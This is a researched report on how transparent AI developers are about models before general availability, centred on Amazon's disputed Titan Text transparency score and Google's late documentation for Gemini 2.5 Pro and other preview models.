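# Evaluating the transparency of AI models before general availability

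## What is a pre-release model, and what does it mean to rate its transparency?

A pre-release model is an AI model that people already use but that its developer has not yet declared generally available, meaning open to all eligible customers as a finished and supported product. Most of the models discussed here are foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once at great expense and that many businesses then adapt to their own purposes. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most foundation models reach the public in stages. Staff use them first, then perhaps a few invited customers, then anyone willing to try a product labelled "preview" or "beta". Researchers who rate developers on how much they disclose must decide at which stage a rating is fair, and developers have sometimes disputed their choice.

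### The stages of release

At the stage of internal use, only the developer's own staff and software can use the model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, say that models used internally typically write code, generate training data, test other models and maintain the developer's infrastructure. They count any model that does such work as internally deployed, even if customers can use it too. Most earlier writers counted only models that no outsider can reach, and only this narrower sense marks a stage of release. The public usually learns little about internal use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on external releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds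 that governments generally cannot see internal use either.

A private preview adds a few outside testers, chosen by the developer or the cloud company hosting the model. Google Cloud, for example, lets customers apply and accepts them at its sole discretion. The terms tend to be strict. Microsoft's November 2026 conditions for early-access previews let customers test the product internally and send feedback, but forbid them to use it in live operations or share it with anyone, and bind them to confidentiality. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, treats everything a customer observes about a beta service as confidential, including the fact that the service exists, although the same terms let customers publish benchmark results for AWS services in general if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test. So even when a private-preview model has been publicly announced, its testers are not free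 to describe their experience with it.

In a public preview, anyone may use the model, but the developer still withholds some of its usual promises. In 2022, Microsoft distinguished between private and public previews in its terms for certain cloud products. Private previews were for a few invited customers and came without formal support. Public previews were open to any customer with the right licence and came with support, but without the normal service level agreement, in which a provider guarantees such things as uptime. Microsoft now also warns that preview versions of AI models may behave unexpectedly, produce more harmful content and be easier to jailbreak (manipulate with prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). During a public preview, outsiders can test for these problems themselves, even if the developer hasn't documented them.

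A restricted release also goes to selected users, but the developer doesn't promise general availability, often because it considers the model too dangerous to release widely. In the best-known case, from April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led the company not to make it generally available. Mythos Preview was therefore not a preview in the cloud companies' sense, despite its name. What the public knows about a restricted model depends almost wholly on what the developer chooses to write, and Anthropic wrote a great deal about this one.

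General availability is the stage when every eligible customer can use the model under ordinary terms. Google Cloud describes products at this stage as "open to all customers, ready for production use" and, where applicable, backed by a service level agreement. Its previews are "not necessarily feature-complete", have no such agreement, and last about six months on average. AWS promises customers at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues any material function they are using in a generally available service.

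These are commercial labels that tell a customer how far to rely on a product. Google Cloud's *And then there were two* (2020), the post in which the company cut its launch stages from four to two, lists "production-worthiness, supportability, polish, and price" as what a stage signals. The definitions don't require a company to publish how it trained or tested a model. Microsoft does tell customers to read the model card before they use a preview model, but it leaves the model's provider to decide whether to publish one.

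The labels also vary in meaning, even within one company. Google Cloud intends previews for test environments only, unless it states otherwise. In its mid-2026 model list for the Gemini API, Google states that a preview model "may be used for production", will typically have billing enabled, and can be withdrawn with two weeks' notice. Some previews never lead to a stable release under the same name. The list shows Gemini 3 Pro Preview as shut down and includes no stable Gemini 3 Pro. Statutes have their own triggers for legal duties, and California's SB 53 already covers internal use.

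### The gradient of release

Researchers needed a way to describe release without relying on vendors' terms. Irene Solaiman, of the AI platform Hugging Face, proposed the most influential one. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviewed systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged them by how much of each system outsiders could access.

| Level | What outsiders can reach | Examples |
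|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and sometimes not even the knowledge that the system exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system as time passes | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | The model, through an interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | The model, through a programming interface that may allow some adaptation | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
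| Downloadable | The model itself, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, including training data and code | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Developers can also restrict the hosted, cloud-based and downloadable levels to chosen users. Solaiman argues that as systems become more open, outsiders can audit and study them more easily, but developers find misuse harder to control. In one of her examples, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible harms. In another, Stability AI tried a similar sequence with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering a hosted version first, but the plan failed when the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) leaked 12 days later.

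The vendors' stages only partly match the gradient. A private preview is roughly gated access through a programming interface. A public preview and a generally available model can sit at the same point on the gradient, because the same customers send the same requests to the same interface and only the support terms change. The step from private to public preview therefore affects what outsiders can find out more than the step from public preview to general availability does.

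A model can be available but still hard to use. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which determines whether a component is available, from access, which also depends on money, technical skill and documentation. For instance, anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally requires at least $200,000 worth of processors. They note that thin documentation can also limit research.

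### Transparency, safety and explanation

Transparency here means disclosure to outsiders. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in this sense, measuring a developer's transparency by the information it shares about its models. The index, led from Stanford University, consists of 100 yes-or-no questions called indicators. "Upstream" indicators cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. "Model" indicators cover its properties, abilities and risks, and "downstream" indicators cover its distribution and use. In 2023 the researchers applied the indicators to ten developers, judging each by one flagship model. Scores ranged from 12 to 54, with a mean of 37.

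Computer scientists also use "transparency" for efforts to explain why a model produced a particular output, but Bommasani and colleagues exclude that meaning. A model can have one kind of transparency without the other. For example, a bank might understand exactly why a model flagged a payment as fraud without knowing whose data the developer trained it on.

A high transparency score is not evidence that a model is harmless. As Bommasani and colleagues write, "Transparency does not equate to responsibility". For example, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too risky for general sale but published a 244-page card for it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this was the company's first card for a model it did not offer commercially.

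Many ordinary models come with much less documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a check of 100 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers of all sizes post their work. More than 90% covered architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Even these figures may overstate how well the typical model is documented. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) cites an analysis of 32,000 cards that found an evaluation section in only 15% and a limitations section in 17%. The two analyses probably used different standards, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the smaller sample favoured more complete cards.

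Individual developers also disclose more about some subjects than others. In the 2023 index, developers earned on average 62% of the points for describing what their models could do and 24% of the points for describing risks. Even a long document can leave out basic information about a model. Anthropic published a lengthy system card when it released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public. The card says much about how the models behaved in tests, but *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists the number of parameters, the architecture and the training data as undisclosed.

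### Model cards and system cards

Most of what a developer discloses about a model appears in its model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a one- or two-page record. Their template has nine parts: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They wanted results broken down by group so that a buyer could see, for example, whether a face-analysis system worked worse for darker-skinned women. Their worked examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. They also asked for the model's version, which matters for pre-release models because developers save new versions, called checkpoints, during training, and the one that testers examined may not be the one that customers receive.

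The model card template made modest demands and allowed developers to leave some information out. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary methods. They also warned, as The AI Downside points out, that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

The model card is too limited for general-purpose models. According to *EvalCards* (2025), it has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. A chatbot's behaviour also depends on the filters, instructions and other software around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system. The two names now overlap in use, but a system card from a leading developer usually covers safety testing in much more depth. Anthropic's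 system card for Mythos Preview covers cybersecurity skills, alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended) and users' experiences. According to The AI Downside, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes more than 5,000 hours of adversarial testing by over 400 outside experts. Both cards are the developers' own descriptions of their products.

### Ratings, evaluations and audits

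Outsiders can examine a developer's product in several ways, which differ mainly in what the outsiders need to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the general term covering both evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or organisation, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true.

A third-party rating such as the transparency index requires only public documents, not access to the model. Bommasani and colleagues searched for published information under a fixed protocol, scored what they found, and let the ten developers contest their scores, which eight did.

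Evaluators need the model itself, or a checkpoint of it, to run a pre-deployment evaluation. Government institutes in Britain and the United States run such tests, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. The results may not hold for long, since developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

An audit examines more than the product itself. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors secure access to a model's internals and training processes, and to the developer's allocation of computing power, governance records and staff, so they could check the developer's claims as well as measure the model. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. The top two are not yet feasible.

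A developer that publishes how much computing power it used to train a model can earn a point for doing so in a transparency rating. An evaluator who sends the model test questions learns how it performs but can't directly confirm the published figure. An auditor with the training records can check whether the figure is true.

A private preview keeps most evaluators from trying a model, but researchers can still rate its transparency by checking what its developer has published. A model whose developer has published almost nothing will score close to zero. In 2023, the index gave Amazon's Titan Text, then in private preview, the lowest score of the ten models. Amazon and the Stanford researchers disagreed about whether that score reflected secrecy or only the model's early stage. Their disagreement leaves open whether anyone can fairly rate a model before general availability, what its developer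 owes the public by that date, and how developers respond when outsiders rate or audit them.

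## Was it premature to rate Amazon's Titan Text in private preview?

Amazon publicly objected when Titan Text, its language model for business customers, scored 12 out of 100 for transparency in October 2023. In Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows*, company spokesperson Nathan Strauss said that Titan Text was still in private preview and that it would be "premature to gauge the transparency of a foundation model" before it was ready for general availability.

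Strauss's statement is one sentence long and gives no reasons. Amazon had also contested some of its scores with the researchers, who had promised to keep those exchanges private. *AI's big players all flunked a major transparency assessment of their LLMs* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's authors, would not say how Amazon had responded. The arguments for Amazon below are therefore ones it could have made, but it is not known whether it did.

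Amazon may have meant that much of the information did not exist yet. The index's indicators allow a rough check of this. Or it may have meant that the information existed but that developers have no obligation to disclose it to anyone before launch. The index's scores can't settle whether that obligation exists.

### How a private preview came into the index

Bommasani and colleagues chose companies first, then a flagship model from each. They wanted a varied group of established companies that developed influential models and that they could follow from year to year. The flagship was the model they judged most prominent or most capable, given the company's own description. Amazon easily met the criteria for companies, and Titan Text was included as its flagship.

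The researchers counted only what developers had made public by 15 September 2023. On that day, neither Titan Text nor Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers reach it, had been declared generally available. Amazon announced Bedrock's general availability on 28 September. Durner, a customer, noted in *Amazon Bedrock is GA* that Titan Text was still in private preview.

The index has 32 upstream indicators, 33 model indicators and 35 downstream indicators. Two researchers separately scored each developer on each indicator, recording a source and a reason for each score. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores, which statisticians would call substantial after allowing for chance, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had two business weeks to object.

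The scoring was generous. The researchers usually awarded a point that was only half earned, and a developer could generally earn a point by stating outright that it did not do the thing in question. A preview model therefore did not have to score zero for features it lacked. A developer with no feedback mechanism, for example, could have earned the point by saying so. Such statements were very rare, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

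The researchers were less careful in describing Titan Text's stage of release. They used Solaiman's gradient, which includes a step for gradual release, with a staged rollout to initial testers as the example. That step fits a private preview well. But they listed Titan Text as available through an API, in the same category as GPT-4 and Claude 2, without noting in the list that Amazon chose who could send requests.

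The API label probably helped Amazon's score. Titan Text earned one point for giving outsiders black-box access, meaning they could send the model inputs and see its outputs, and another because third parties could evaluate its limitations. If AWS's confidentiality terms for beta services were the same in 2023 as they are now, the point for third-party evaluation was generous. Without these two points, Amazon would have scored ten.

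Inflection-1, from the start-up Inflection, was less accessible than Titan Text but was still included in the index. Bommasani and colleagues list it as having no outside access, with an API to come, and place it at the fully closed end of the gradient. It scored 21. Although no outside business could build on the model, people could talk to Pi, the Inflection chatbot built on it, which the researchers scored for the downstream indicators.

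Having a live product probably explains most of Inflection's lead over Amazon. Inflection earned 14 downstream points to Amazon's 6, which accounts for eight of the nine points between them. On the other 65 indicators, Inflection had 7 points and Amazon 6. But Inflection earned points that Amazon didn't for publishing a central document about its model, results from tests of its capabilities, and a description of its limitations. A company can evidently publish this information before opening its model to outside developers.

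### The score without the indicators that a preview cannot meet

Every developer earned seven of the 12 points that Amazon received. All ten companies disclosed their models' input and output types, distribution channels, terms of service and permitted uses, and all ten earned two points for their policies on user data. Amazon's other five points were the two for access already mentioned and three for describing the model's capabilities, its safeguards against harm and its release process. The domain totals below, for all ten developers, are taken from the published scores.

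| Developer and model | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total (of 100) | Without downstream (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 | 36 |
| Hugging Face, BLOOMZ | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 | 37 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 | 27 |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2 | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 | 29 |
| Google, PaLM 2 | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 | 21 |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 | 20 |
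| Cohere, Command | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 | 19 |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 | 11 |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 7 |
| Amazon, Titan Text | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Mean | 7.2 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 37.0 | 21.3 |

If Strauss was right that the rating came too early, Amazon's rank should improve once it is no longer penalized on indicators that a preview model can't meet. Bommasani and colleagues concede that Amazon could not receive the two points for notices and disclaimers shown to users, because it had no public user interface by the cutoff date. They also suggest that the early stage of Titan Text may partly explain its zeros on three indicators about model updates: a versioning protocol, a change log and a policy on retiring old models. With all five points, Amazon would have scored 17 and still ranked last.

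Dropping the whole downstream group is a much bigger concession, and it is too generous to Amazon, since a company can publish usage rules during a preview, and Amazon did. Even so, Amazon scores only 6 of the remaining 65 points (9%), against a mean of 21.3 (33%). Its score falls from 32% of the mean to 28%. About 15 of the 25 points by which Amazon trailed the mean overall came from the upstream and model groups, where the preview is a weaker excuse.

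Some of those 65 indicators still depend on outside access to the model. Three measure that access directly. Four cover whether third parties have evaluated, or could evaluate, the model's capabilities, limitations, risks and safeguards. Five cover whether outsiders could reproduce the developer's own tests, which is hard without the model.

Another three indicators require that, by the time of the model's "initial release", the developer has reported rigorous tests of its capabilities, of unintentional harms such as bias, and of intentional harms such as fraud. Amazon could reasonably argue that a private preview is not an initial release and that the deadline had therefore not passed.

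| Indicators counted | Titan Text | Mean of the ten | Next-lowest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 12 (12%) | 37.0 (37%) | Inflection, 21 |
| 65, without the downstream group | 6 (9%) | 21.3 (33%) | Inflection, 7 |
| 53, also without the 12 that depend on access | 4 (8%) | 17.0 (32%) | AI21 Labs, 6 |
| 50, also without the three with a release deadline | 4 (8%) | 16.2 (32%) | AI21 Labs and Inflection, 6 |

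Without the downstream indicators, Amazon's share of the points is still low, but it is no longer clearly last, trailing the next company by only one or two points. The two scorers initially disagreed on nearly 15% of all scores, so a gap that small could depend on how strictly a scorer read a web page. The index is good evidence that Amazon had disclosed very little about Titan Text, but weak evidence that it was more secretive than AI21 Labs or Inflection.

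The mean is also a demanding standard, because three of the ten developers had released their models' weights and disclosed far more about how they built their models. A fairer comparison for Amazon is with the five other companies that the index lists as offering access only through an API: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere and AI21 Labs. They average 13.6 points on the last 50 indicators, while Amazon has 4.

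The comparison with AI21 Labs poses a particular problem for Strauss's argument. Outside developers could already use its Jurassic-2 through an API, yet AI21 Labs also scored zero on all 32 upstream indicators, which cover disclosures about subjects such as data, labour and computing power. The two companies got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, largely because both had so many zeros. Amazon may not have disclosed upstream information because Titan Text was in private preview, but companies past that stage didn't disclose it either.

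### Titan Text after general availability

AWS (2023) announced on 29 November that Titan Text Express and a smaller model, Titan Text Lite, were generally available in five of its regions. The announcement came 75 days after the index's cutoff date and about five weeks after Strauss's statement. AWS described Express as optimised for English, with support for more than 100 other languages still in preview. The launch post, *Amazon Titan Image Generator, Multimodal Embeddings, and Text models are now available*, also introduced a new image generator in preview.

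Express was probably the model the researchers had rated, or a close variant. Durner quotes a notice that "Titan Text G1 - Express" was the new name for Titan Text Large from 18 September 2023, three days after the cutoff. But Amazon could have trained the model further before selling it, so the name change doesn't prove that the checkpoint stayed the same.

The second edition of the index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (May 2024), used the same 100 indicators, so Amazon's scores before and after general availability can be compared. Amazon rose 29 points to 41, with Titan Text Express, but remained well below the mean of 58 across what were now 14 developers. Titan Text was therefore much better documented once it was generally available than it had been in preview, at least by the index's measure.

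The scores don't show how much of Amazon's 29-point gain came from the launch. AI21 Labs and OpenAI also entered the same models again, and leaving private preview can't explain their gains because both models were already past it in 2023. AI21 Labs rose 50 points with Jurassic-2, from 25 to 75, and OpenAI rose one point with GPT-4, from 48 to 49. The average of 25.5 points is close to Amazon's 29, but the two gains are 49 points apart, too far to establish what Amazon would have gained without a launch.

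The researchers had also changed how they gathered information. In 2023 they had searched companies' documents themselves. For the new edition, each participating developer named its own flagship model and reported its practices for the 100 indicators, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which runs the index. On average, each report included previously unpublished information on 16 indicators. Stanford CRFM's (2024) summary of the edition calls the switch to these reports "the big change" in its process.

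Amazon's score could have risen because the launch led it to publish more, because the researchers asked it for more, or because its own staff pointed to pages that a search had missed. The total scores don't separate these causes. To isolate the effect of general availability, someone would have had to score Titan Text by the 2023 method shortly before 29 November and again shortly after.

The 2023 scores allow a rough estimate of the launch's effect. Titan Text scored 2 out of 30 on the 15 model indicators that depend on access or a release date and the 15 downstream indicators on user interfaces, updates, feedback and impact. The five other API-only developers averaged 11.6. If the launch had only brought Amazon up to their level, it would have gained about ten points, roughly a third of its actual gain. The other 19 would then reflect the new method, or things that Amazon could have disclosed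 during the preview. Amazon may not have behaved like its competitors, but the estimate suggests that the launch alone did not cause most of the rise.

Other developers were not open about everything even after their models became generally available. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* found that most or all companies remained secretive about the copyright status of training data, access to that data, the labour behind it, and the effects of models once in use. Of these subjects, a developer learns most about the last by having customers.

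### Should the researchers have waited?

The most natural reason to wait is that a preview exists so the developer can change the product. This reason applies best to test results, because a measurement of accuracy or bias describes one checkpoint, and further training may make it wrong by launch. Publishing such figures early may mislead later customers, so a company has a decent excuse for withholding them until the model is settled.

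Being in private preview doesn't excuse a lack of disclosure on the upstream indicators. By the time customers are using a model, its developer has already collected data, arranged for people to work on it and used a great deal of electricity. More training only adds to those totals. Amazon could have published dated figures and revised them at launch.

Amazon could also have said that hardly anyone was affected, since the customers in a private preview are few and have agreed to test an unfinished product. Bommasani and colleagues defend disclosure largely as a means of public accountability, and a company seems to have little to account for when the public can't use its model. Some downstream indicators also look odd for a private preview. It makes little sense to ask a company for the geographic spread of its users when it has chosen each of them.

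But people who aren't customers also have a stake in a model. Bommasani and colleagues connect the upstream indicators to copyright, privacy, working conditions and the environment. A novelist whose books are in the training data has the same interest in knowing that whether the model has ten customers or ten million. Businesses considering the model also need information early, because they use previews to decide what to build on. Bommasani and colleagues urge companies that deploy models to press developers for disclosure while choosing a model and negotiating the contract. Amazon could answer a tester's questions privately, but the novelist wouldn't see the answers.

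Amazon had some precedent for treating public release as the point when disclosure is due. In July 2023 it joined other companies in voluntary commitments, announced by the White House, to be transparent about "new significant model public releases" above a certain level of capability. That wording favours Amazon, because a private preview is not a public release. But the same document defined the level by reference to "currently released models, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan". Three months before Strauss said it was too early to judge Titan Text, Amazon had agreed to a document that counted Titan as released. The name may have meant the wider Titan family, which also included a model for search and similar tasks. Even so, the family's status was less clear than he implied.

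Preview documents can also become outdated. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "documentation transience" for the general problem, in which a developer changes a model and the old documentation no longer fits. One of their examples is BLOOMZ, an open model that its developers derived from an earlier one, BLOOM. The developers had documented BLOOM's environmental impact in detail but did not disclose the additional impact of making BLOOMZ. Anyone could download BLOOMZ, so the problem is not limited to previews. Version numbers and change logs help at any stage, and the index awards points for both. Waiting saves a developer the work of writing the documents twice, which might excuse a small start-up but is a poor reason for Amazon to wait.

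The complaint of unequal treatment is stronger. GPT-4 had been out for six months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence, which gave outsiders time to test it and OpenAI time to build up policies and change logs. Ranking Titan Text alongside it meant comparing products of different ages. The recalculation suggests that this lost Amazon some points but does not explain most of its deficit.

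The selection of companies was uneven too. Bommasani and colleagues left out several East Asian developers that they considered important, because these often had not published enough "to even attempt evaluation". Amazon had also published very little about Titan Text, but they gave it a score of 12 and ranked it last. Either policy is defensible, but a developer in Amazon's position might fairly ask why it was scored when companies that had published even less were not.

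Printing the release stage beside each score would have been better than leaving Amazon out. Omitting Amazon would have deprived readers of accurate information about one of the world's largest technology companies and shown other developers that they could avoid a rating by withholding a launch. The release stage would have been easy to include, since both Axios and Lazzaro reported that Titan Text was in private preview.

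The researchers could also have marked some indicators "Not Applicable", as companies asked them to do in the 2024 edition. Excluding the five indicators that Bommasani and colleagues linked to Titan Text's stage or lack of an interface would have given Amazon 12 points out of 95, or 13%, a tiny change. But a developer could then get inconvenient indicators excluded by keeping its model in preview, and scores with different denominators are harder to compare.

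The rating was not premature as an account of what the public could learn about Titan Text on 15 September 2023. It would have been premature as a judgement of how open Amazon would be at launch, and readers might easily interpret a last-place ranking that way. Amazon can fairly complain about the missing label and a modest number of points.

The remaining possibility is that Strauss meant Amazon had no duty to give the public information about the model until it became generally available. On that view, the information was due on 29 November 2023. Nearly six months later, Titan Text Express still missed 59 of the 100 indicators in a rating based on Amazon's own report.

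## Can a developer postpone documentation by calling a public model a preview?

Amazon could argue that only invited customers had access to Titan Text. Google had no such argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it launched as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and opened to all users of its free Gemini app within days. It published no model card at launch. Google had promised in three sets of voluntary commitments to publish safety information about its most advanced models, and critics accused it of breaking those promises. Google replied that a model card was coming and that it would publish a fuller technical report once the model was generally available.

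### The Gemini 2.5 Pro timeline

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google launches Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" | 0 |
| 2 April | Google tells *Fortune* that a report and model cards are "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page model card | 22 |
| 6 May | Google releases a second version, labelled "preview" | 42 |
| 9 May | Google updates the card, by now 17 pages long | 45 |
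| 5 June | Google releases a third version, also a preview | 72 |
| 17 June | Google declares the third version generally available and publishes the technical report | 84 |

The public therefore used the model for 22 days without a model card and for 84 days without the technical report. Willison (2025) noted at the time, in *Trying out the new Gemini 2.5 model family*, that the report came out on the day of general availability. Google kept to its own schedule, which its critics thought was wrong.

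A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before releasing it (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). After the model card appeared, Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google explained in the updated card that it publishes one technical report per model family and would release the next one after the 2.5 series became generally available (Google, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*).

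Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page card "meager" and part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He complained that it gave no results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into producing dangerous material. He said Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold back the results until full release. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the launch to selling a car or a plane first and looking into its safety later.

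By 9 May Google had updated the card with results from tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, and these results bear on Bankston's two explanations. This policy defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of these levels. But the March version had crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the critical level as an early warning. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level, and it promised to test more often and work faster on safeguards.

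Google also wrote that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It did not say when it ran its frontier tests of 2.5. It may have launched the model based on the 2.0 results and completed the new tests afterwards, or it may have had the new results in March and withheld them. The spokesperson's statement about pre-release testing doesn't show which happened, because it referred to development and "assurance" evaluations, which are separate from the frontier tests in the card.

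### What Google had promised

Google joined the White House commitments in July 2023, the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI that October, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. None of the three mentions general availability.

| Commitment | What the companies agreed to publish | What triggers the duty | Does it cover a public preview? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Reports on safety evaluations, limitations, societal risks and adversarial tests | A significant public release of a model more powerful than the existing state of the art | Yes, if the model is powerful enough |
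| G7 code, October 2023 | Capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses | A significant new release of an advanced AI system | Probably, since the code does not exempt previews |
| Seoul, May 2024 | How the company carries out its safety evaluations, and any role for outsiders | No particular release, though companies must assess risks before deployment | Yes, whatever the label |

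The White House commitment is the clearest of these on previews. A model that anyone can use has been publicly released in the ordinary sense. Google also advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", which suggested that it was powerful enough for the commitment to apply. Nolan and Kahn judged that the model was almost certainly covered.

Google has a better defence on timing. The companies promised to publish reports, but not on the day of release, so a card published three weeks after release doesn't break the letter of the commitment. The delay does defeat much of the purpose, because the White House reports were supposed to describe limitations that affect what a model is suitable for, and people who start using a model in March can't take those limitations into account until they learn about them in April.

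Google's position is also weaker on content. The White House commitment calls for the results of adversarial testing and a discussion of effects such as unfairness and bias. Even in the 17-page card, the figures for general content safety came from automated tests, not human red-teaming, and Google gave them only as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the March version, for example, it reported a drop of 7 percentage points in text responses that broke its safety rules, but it gave neither model's rate, so readers can't tell how often the new model still broke them. The card has no section on fairness or bias.

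Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing risk. Nolan and Kahn thought Google might be breaking this promise because it would not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. In the May card, Google acknowledged that outside testers had examined chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but it reported only its own results. The Seoul text lets companies withhold information when publication would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. That exception might justify leaving out the testers' findings on weapons, but it is harder to see how it would justify withholding their names.

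Google's claim that it broke no commitment is thus defensible if one ignores the purpose of the White House reports and the gaps in the card. Bankston concluded that lawmakers should impose clear requirements if companies keep falling short of their voluntary promises.

The Stanford-led index has since become more specific about timing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes two indicators for whether a developer tested its model's capabilities and risks before release and disclosed the results "concurrent with release", and another for whether it disclosed the stages of release. If the experimental launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as its release, Google published its first model card 22 days late and its dangerous-capability results later still, but it was early with both if general availability counts as the release.

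Google chose Gemini 2.5 as its flagship for that edition, but it is unclear whether the model was still a preview then. Wan and colleagues finalised their scores before October 2025, so Google could have made the choice before or after 17 June. If it chose before that date, it volunteered a preview for the kind of rating that Amazon called premature in 2023.

### Other late and missing documents in 2025

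Gemini 2.0 Pro is a more extreme case of the same excuse. Google let the public try the model in early 2025, but Google DeepMind's running list, *Model cards*, still has no card for it. The model "was released as an experimental model only", according to a footnote. The experimental label seems to have delayed documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro and prevented it entirely for 2.0 Pro.

Other companies have published documentation late without citing preview status as the reason. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after launching it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

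OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It told reporters that the model was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. The White House commitment supports this excuse more than it supports Google's, since the companies promised reports only on models that advance the state of the art. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks, though below the level at which the company would refuse to release a model. Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

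General availability did not guarantee prompt documentation either. Google released the stable Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5 February 2025, according to its *Gemini deprecations* page, but the model's card is dated 15 April, 69 days later. An earlier version of the card may have existed, because Google's list shows when each card was last updated. If the April card was the first, Google took longer to document this finished product than it took to document the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro.

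A rule that only set publication dates would not have improved documents that arrived on time but were short and lacked detail. Meta's card for Llama 4, for instance, was about as long and detailed as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety experts criticised it too.

### Previews in 2026

Google now usually publishes a model card on the day a major preview opens. The launch dates below come mostly from Tech Dev Notes' *Changelog* (2026), a copy of the company's release notes, and the card dates from Google DeepMind's list.

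| Model | Stage at launch | Launch | Date on card | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Public preview | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | Never |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public preview | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | Not by late June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Public preview | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 | 7 May 2026 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite (video) | Public preview | 31 March 2026 | 8 April 2026 | Not by late June 2026 |
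| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Public preview | 14 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Not by late June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Generally available | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 |

These are the dates when the cards were last updated, so a card dated the day of launch must have been public by the end of that day. The cards for Veo 3.1 Lite and Robotics-ER 1.6 have later dates. Google may have published them about a week late, or published them on time and revised them afterward.

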